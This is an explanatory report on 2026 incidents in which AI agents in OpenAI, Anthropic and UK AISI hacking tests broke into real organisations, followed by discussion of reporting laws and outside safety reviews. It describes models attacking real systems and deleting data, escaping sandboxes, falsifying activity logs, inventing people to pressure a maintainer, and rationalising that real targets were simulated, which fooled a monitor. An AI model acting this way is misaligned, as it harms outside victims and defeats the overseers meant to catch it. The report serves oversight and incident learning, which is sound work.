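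There are reasons to withhold some of this. Full records of a successful attack could help someone repeat it and might expose other companies' secrets. These reasons apply much less to the prompt or to an account of how OpenAI's staff made their decisions.

METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis using about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI that included the agents' unedited reasoning. It explains the agents' behaviour in far more depth than OpenAI's report does. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. All three warnings came before that period, and the 19 July alert and the response to it came after. Nobody independent has published an examination of how OpenAI handled the warnings or the alert.

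The report is weakest in explaining staff decisions during the incident. It records that on-call staff advised against stopping the test on 27 June, but not what they knew about the events of May, whom they consulted or what would have changed their minds. A blameless post-mortem could answer those questions without naming anyone. OpenAI wrote that the report focused on technical lessons and that the company was separately reviewing its response to alignment incidents.

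Government lawyers may get some of these answers first. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August while investigating the breach, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. California sued in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

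## Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It found that Claude models had got onto the internet during tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, after finding runs in which Claude might have got online. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. On Monday 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it had been using. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three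 organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so the incidents might never have come to light without the review.

Six of the 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, even if it didn't.

### How Claude got online

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that the network was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about access and neither had checked the connection carefully enough. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data. Claude used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's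 agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied users' data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
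| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. But Irregular was also the outside testing firm in the incidents at OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. When several developers rely on the same firm, one weakness in its methods can affect them all.

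### What the first search missed

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that it tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to quit did not work. The model then broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

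That brought the total to seven runs in four incidents, all in tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again is modest evidence that the search can catch such incidents, because the staff who designed it already knew what those four looked like.

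Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. By the formula used earlier for OpenAI's random traffic checks, reading 5% of the runs would give only a 26% chance of including at least one of the six that led to break-ins. A 95% chance would require reading about 39% of the runs, and reviewers would still learn of each break-in only after it had happened. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, welcomed the quick disclosure but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

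### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were offline, the models had described the targets as simulated in their written reasoning, and the newest model had stopped on its own.

On 31 August, Anthropic described an operational security failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

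Several experiments had changed Anthropic's view. In one, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system but seldom did so during the task.

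The researchers also edited the record of the incident and let Mythos 5 continue from there. Stronger hints that the network was real made the model more likely to say so, but did not significantly change what it did. When a line in the record stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

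These replays also undermined the most hopeful part of the July report. The internal research model had stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was a real company, and Anthropic had tentatively taken this as a sign that more advanced models behave better. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7 was easier to deter than Mythos 5. It identified the company as real but treated it as a participant arranged by the organisers. In replays of the original record, it went on to interact with the company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A better prompt might therefore have prevented this incident, which supports Anthropic's original view more for Opus 4.7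 than for Mythos 5.

Closing the internet connection would probably have prevented all four incidents. But Mythos 5 also often broke limits in properly configured settings, so the open connection was not the whole problem. Anthropic gave it simulated programming and data tasks that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, and it tried to get out in 59% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 tried in none of its runs. Such tasks are probably uncommon in ordinary work, so the 59% doesn't predict how customers' agents would behave. The result still matters to customers because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

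Anthropic also gave lawmakers its first explanation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's stance on AI legislation, that its letter to Congress blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

On 4 August, five days after Anthropic's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident of its own. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

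| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Because the runs influenced one another in this way, nine out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in separate tests.

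AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain what happened. Faulty prompts did contribute in some runs by leading the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team began checking within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding one. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar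 behaviour. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged the possible harm and continued. This is worse than Anthropic's September finding that plainly telling the model the host was real mostly deterred it. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the AISI record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. However, AISI saw other models make similar attacks in simulated tests.

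Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### New conditions for hacking tests

During the pause in its evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

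Anthropic also set conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, and says it follows the same conditions. Most of the conditions address something that had gone wrong.

| What went wrong | New condition |
| --- | --- |
| The machines were online by mistake | No internet access by default, and a check of the configuration before every evaluation |
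| The prompt set no limits | The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed |
| Some targets became unreachable | Testers confirm beforehand that the task can be solved |
| Nobody noticed the break-ins | A monitor that knows the permitted scope ends any run that goes outside it and alerts a person |

Testers should also phrase limits as instructions. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" but someone has misconfigured the network, a model that finds a website has some reason to think the site is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection is open.

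Before an evaluation, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape it, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. External tests had resumed under these conditions by the end of August.

The company also checked whether its older monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. One offline monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor did catch the internal research model's incident, but only because the model's reasoning described the harm it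 had caused. A company could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises a flag, though this would take more computing and produce more false alarms.

### Faulty training environments and dismissed alerts

Anthropic suspects that some of the recklessness came from reinforcement learning, in which models practise on many tasks, called environments. If cheating is one way to get a high score, or the only way, training rewards the model for ignoring limits.

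The company had seen signs of this months earlier. In February 2026, a model in training, Mythos Preview, began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. By spring, its staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. They also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

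In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a new review before it could be used in another training run.

Models still trained in some faulty environments. In some cases the automated monitors had correctly flagged the environments, but human reviewers dismissed the alerts as false positives, so training continued. Anthropic has not explained these misjudgments, though reviewers with a growing backlog and many doubtful flags would be likely to make them. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with the alert of 27 June. A more sensitive detector would not have helped in either case. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing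 alerts. A company could measure how often reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts by having a second person recheck a random sample of the dismissed ones.

To test the effect of faulty environments, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of them. This version attacked in 38% of runs in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while none of eight production models did. This shows that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to attack outsiders, but not that this caused the incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder forms of it did not become more common as training went on.

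Anthropic identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions, one of them with early environments that taught the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without those environments did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the normal variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the environments a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

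### METR's investigation

In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, and they can extend it. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face review, which covered a single week.

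METR had not published its conclusions by early December 2026. Two other METR publications on Anthropic appeared that autumn, but neither resulted from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the company's own risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that a November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is also separate.

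For now, the detailed account of the four incidents comes only from Anthropic. Its researchers relied heavily on language models to grade the replays and could not check every grade by hand. They have published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine that case, but have withheld the others to protect the organisations that Claude attacked.

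## Reporting laws and outside reviews of company safety documents

The public knows that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations mainly because the two companies disclosed it. When the break-ins happened, California already required AI developers to report serious incidents, but state officials concluded that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What the laws require

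California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

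New York and Illinois use California's definition of an incident but allow less time to report one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write more detailed rules. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

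The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

| Law | In force | Who receives reports | Usual deadline | Outside checks |
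| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No audit required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Annual independent audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | The code asks for outside model evaluations, with exceptions |

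A Californian incident report could fit into a paragraph. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it, and says whether it involved internal use of a model. By comparison, OpenAI's voluntary account of the Hugging Face breach ran to 37 pages.

No official count of reports is available yet. California's emergency office must start issuing annual anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Illinois will also publish aggregated information, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state's agency must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A low count will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that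 few incidents happened or that few were reported. At a hearing in August 2026, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### Whether developers had to report the summer's break-ins

The three state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of the four require actual harm. Two cover deaths or injuries that follow a theft of model weights or a loss of control. The third covers a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The 2026 break-ins caused none of these harms.

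The fourth category covers deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break it into conditions, all of which an incident must meet. They applied them to the Hugging Face breach in July. The table adds what emerged later and compares the breach with Anthropic's incidents.

| Condition | Hugging Face breach | Break-ins during Anthropic's tests |
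| --- | --- | --- |
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Probably met, since agents falsified logs | Doubtful, since the known deception was mostly aimed at outsiders |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Arguably met, since the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception | Arguably met, for the same reason |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Disputed |

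When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services had already told lawmakers on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

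The office may be right about the law, because the condition on catastrophic risk is hard to meet. The breach cost little money and injured nobody, and any improvement in a model's hacking skill could be said to raise the risk a little. But the condition makes the law less useful, because a developer has to decide whether an event shows a greater risk of catastrophe before the state receives the information it would need to judge that itself.

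Another gap is that the fourth category covers only deception of the AI's developer. It therefore excludes the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure an outside software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents whether or not the model has been released. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The public learns less about unreleased models, however. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, so a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell would never need one. The quarterly summaries of internal risk should cover such a model, but developers submit them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

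The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better than anything in the state laws. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act applies to the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a filing with the AI Office.

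Shorter deadlines would have changed little in these cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic each announced what they found in July within a week of finding it. The long delays came before discovery, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Illinois's wording might put some pressure on developers to detect incidents faster, because the reporting period starts when the developer has the relevant facts, even if nobody has yet put them together. At OpenAI in June, those facts were spread among several teams, and a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

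### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits this description. In the quoted passage, OpenAI proposes a duty to monitor but does not ask for a lower reporting threshold.

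State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after opposition from OpenAI's leadership, among others. The bill would have required annual outside audits, which might have revealed that OpenAI was running hacking tests without its misalignment monitors. It is less certain that the bill's reporting rule would have helped, because it applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", and lawyers could have had much the same argument about that in 2026.

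Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a basic report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a field such as hacking or biology, or exposes a safety or security failure. During an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice and give details later. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, because nobody can predict every question that an incident will raise.

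A wider reporting duty costs more and can discourage risk assessment, since a company that has to report only what its assessments find can reduce its obligations by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments, and would let companies submit some reports in anonymous or aggregated form.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Some AI developers publish assessments of what could go wrong with their systems, and outsiders have begun to review them. Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, the report covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

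In the section on misalignment, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, partly because it considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. If a model did have such a misalignment, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

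Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they thought the models' limited capabilities explained it better than safeguards or alignment training did. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

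A simplified calculation shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose

risk = *c* × *m* × (1 − *s*),

where *c* is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe covertly, *m* the chance that it is misaligned in a way that would lead it to try, and *s* the chance that safeguards stop it. The numbers in the table are invented, with *m* at 10% throughout.

| | Safeguards work 60% of the time | Safeguards work 30% of the time |
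| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% chance that the model is capable | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| 50% chance that the model is capable | 2% | 3.5% |

Poor safeguards add only 0.06 percentage points to the risk with a weak model but 1.5 points with a strong one, for which the risk is already 25 times as high. METR could therefore agree that the risk was low in July and still regard weak monitoring as a serious problem. A conclusion that depends on limited capability also has to be checked again with every new model. Anthropic itself lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

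The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the document, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method and did not change the conclusions. The company has since offered METR much wider access. This is more useful than a rebuttal would have been, although it does not fix the monitoring.

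### More access, more redaction

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's documents under different terms. In March 2026 it assessed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR (2026) received an unredacted version, then a revised one, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. Outside review can therefore improve a document as well as assess it. The table compares the October review with METR's other work on Anthropic's risk reports and research.

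| Subject | What METR could use | Main conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated research, February report | The report and additional non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | The risk was probably low, mainly because capability was limited |
| Automated research, August report | A private version and extensive non-public data | The risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |
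| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, October | 11 weeks at the company for four researchers | Progress was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years |

The first of these, from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, shows that METR is willing to reject a company's argument in public. The third, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), contains a more specific finding than the October review, as one would expect since the reviewers had more to examine.

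Readers did not get this wider access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement on the central point, while they could at least follow the whole argument in the October review.

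Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but it can withdraw that access, whereas a bank cannot turn away its examiners.

Illinois's audits will remove some of this discretion. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, and the state can demand the audit report. But the developer still hires the auditor, and may prefer one that asks easier questions. A compliance audit is also narrower in scope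 than METR's review, since a company can faithfully follow its own written procedures even when they are too weak.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Seven reviewers gave letter grades on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

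| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D |
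| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but it was 0.02 points short of a C+, and one slightly more generous reviewer could have made up the difference. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is too large to be explained by one reviewer's generosity.

The reviewers relied on public material and a voluntary survey. Five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A company with careful staff but few publications will therefore score badly, while one that publishes good policies can score well even if it doesn't follow them, as long as nobody finds out. This edition came out before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, so those two companies'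 leading grades for risk assessment do not reflect the tests that attacked outsiders. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

The institute also organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and several reviewers run or founded groups that campaign on AI policy. Their views probably have the most effect on the grades for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+. They matter less for information sharing, where reviewers can largely grade by checking whether a document exists.

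The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that voluntary safety commitments have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable. Anthropic loosened its pledge even though it has the best grade for sharing information, so a company can do relatively well on disclosure while retreating from its commitments.

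OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose the most about incidents. Both have published long accounts of their break-ins, and OpenAI also regularly reports smaller cases. Google DeepMind and Meta have opened up by joining Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could go rogue. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

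xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts but has not released error rates for its image filters. Z.ai and DeepSeek release the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test the models directly and more thoroughly than they can test Claude or ChatGPT. But weights do not reveal how the developer monitors its own chatbot or handles an incident, and this is where the Index finds little information.

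### Figures that companies seldom publish

Even the companies with the best grades leave out numbers that would show how well their safeguards work.

| Figure | Why it matters | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from the start of an incident to its detection | Shows whether staff could have limited the damage | Times for a few incidents, including OpenAI's escape in September |
| False positives on real traffic | Shows how many innocent users a safeguard affects | Overall refusal rates from some trials, but rarely the rate for the people most affected |
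| Staff who review alerts and handle incidents | Shows whether anyone has time to respond | Occasional figures, some of them leaked, as with Grok's safety team |
| Near misses | Reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt | Cases the company selects, without a total |

Commercial pressure explains some of the silence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that its biology classifiers produce significant false positives and that competitors promote their looser rules to sell against Anthropic. He gave no rate in the reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted. A precise figure would help biologists choose a model, but it would also help those competitors win customers.

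Some of these figures would mislead if companies published them alone. An average detection time leaves out every incident that nobody has detected. A count of near misses depends on how thoroughly the company searches for them. Suppose one developer reads all 100,000 of its test transcripts and reports 50 near misses, while another reads a random 5% of its own 100,000 and reports four. The second developer looks safer, but its sample suggests a total of about 80. For the count to be useful, a company would also need to report how many records it searched and how it searched them.

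### Confidentiality and learning from incidents

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since records of an incident can help an attacker or expose a victim's data. Protecting trade secrets is the hardest reason to assess. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster development is dangerous, these redactions protect the public as well as Anthropic's lead, but outsiders can't see the removed text to judge which purpose they mainly serve. METR's right to say when a redaction affects its conclusions partly addresses this problem.

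The events of July 2026 are strong evidence for sharing information about incidents, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only by searching its records after OpenAI's announcement. AI developers train their models in similar ways, so when one company finds a weakness, the others have reason to check for it too.

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, to help people learn from mistakes before they become accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report errors and close calls, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. People have a reason to report early, because the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. The organisation that collects the reports is also separate from the one that imposes penalties. In Illinois, by contrast, reports of AI incidents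 will go to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency, which may lead companies to have their lawyers write them.

Computer security has a process for handling details that are temporarily dangerous. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker in private and publishes after a fix is ready. The flaw then gets a number in a public catalogue, so that defenders know they are discussing the same one. This process would work for a jailbreak or a hole in a sandbox, but less well for a model's tendency to break rules, because the developer may have no fix.

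Public databases of AI incidents already exist, including the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They draw mainly on news reports, so they record public failures, such as Grok's, better than break-ins that only the developer could discover. Confidential reports to governments could fill this gap, but only if agencies are allowed to share them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, since the federal government is better placed to act on national security threats. They point out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

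Aviation's system also accepts reports from individuals, so an airline cannot keep a close call secret. SB 53 partly follows this model. It provides a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, and it protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, according to the text of the law posted by Sidley, a law firm. An engineer who saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages in May 2026 could have used that channel, but would first have had to decide whether a few odd messages amounted to a critical safety incident.
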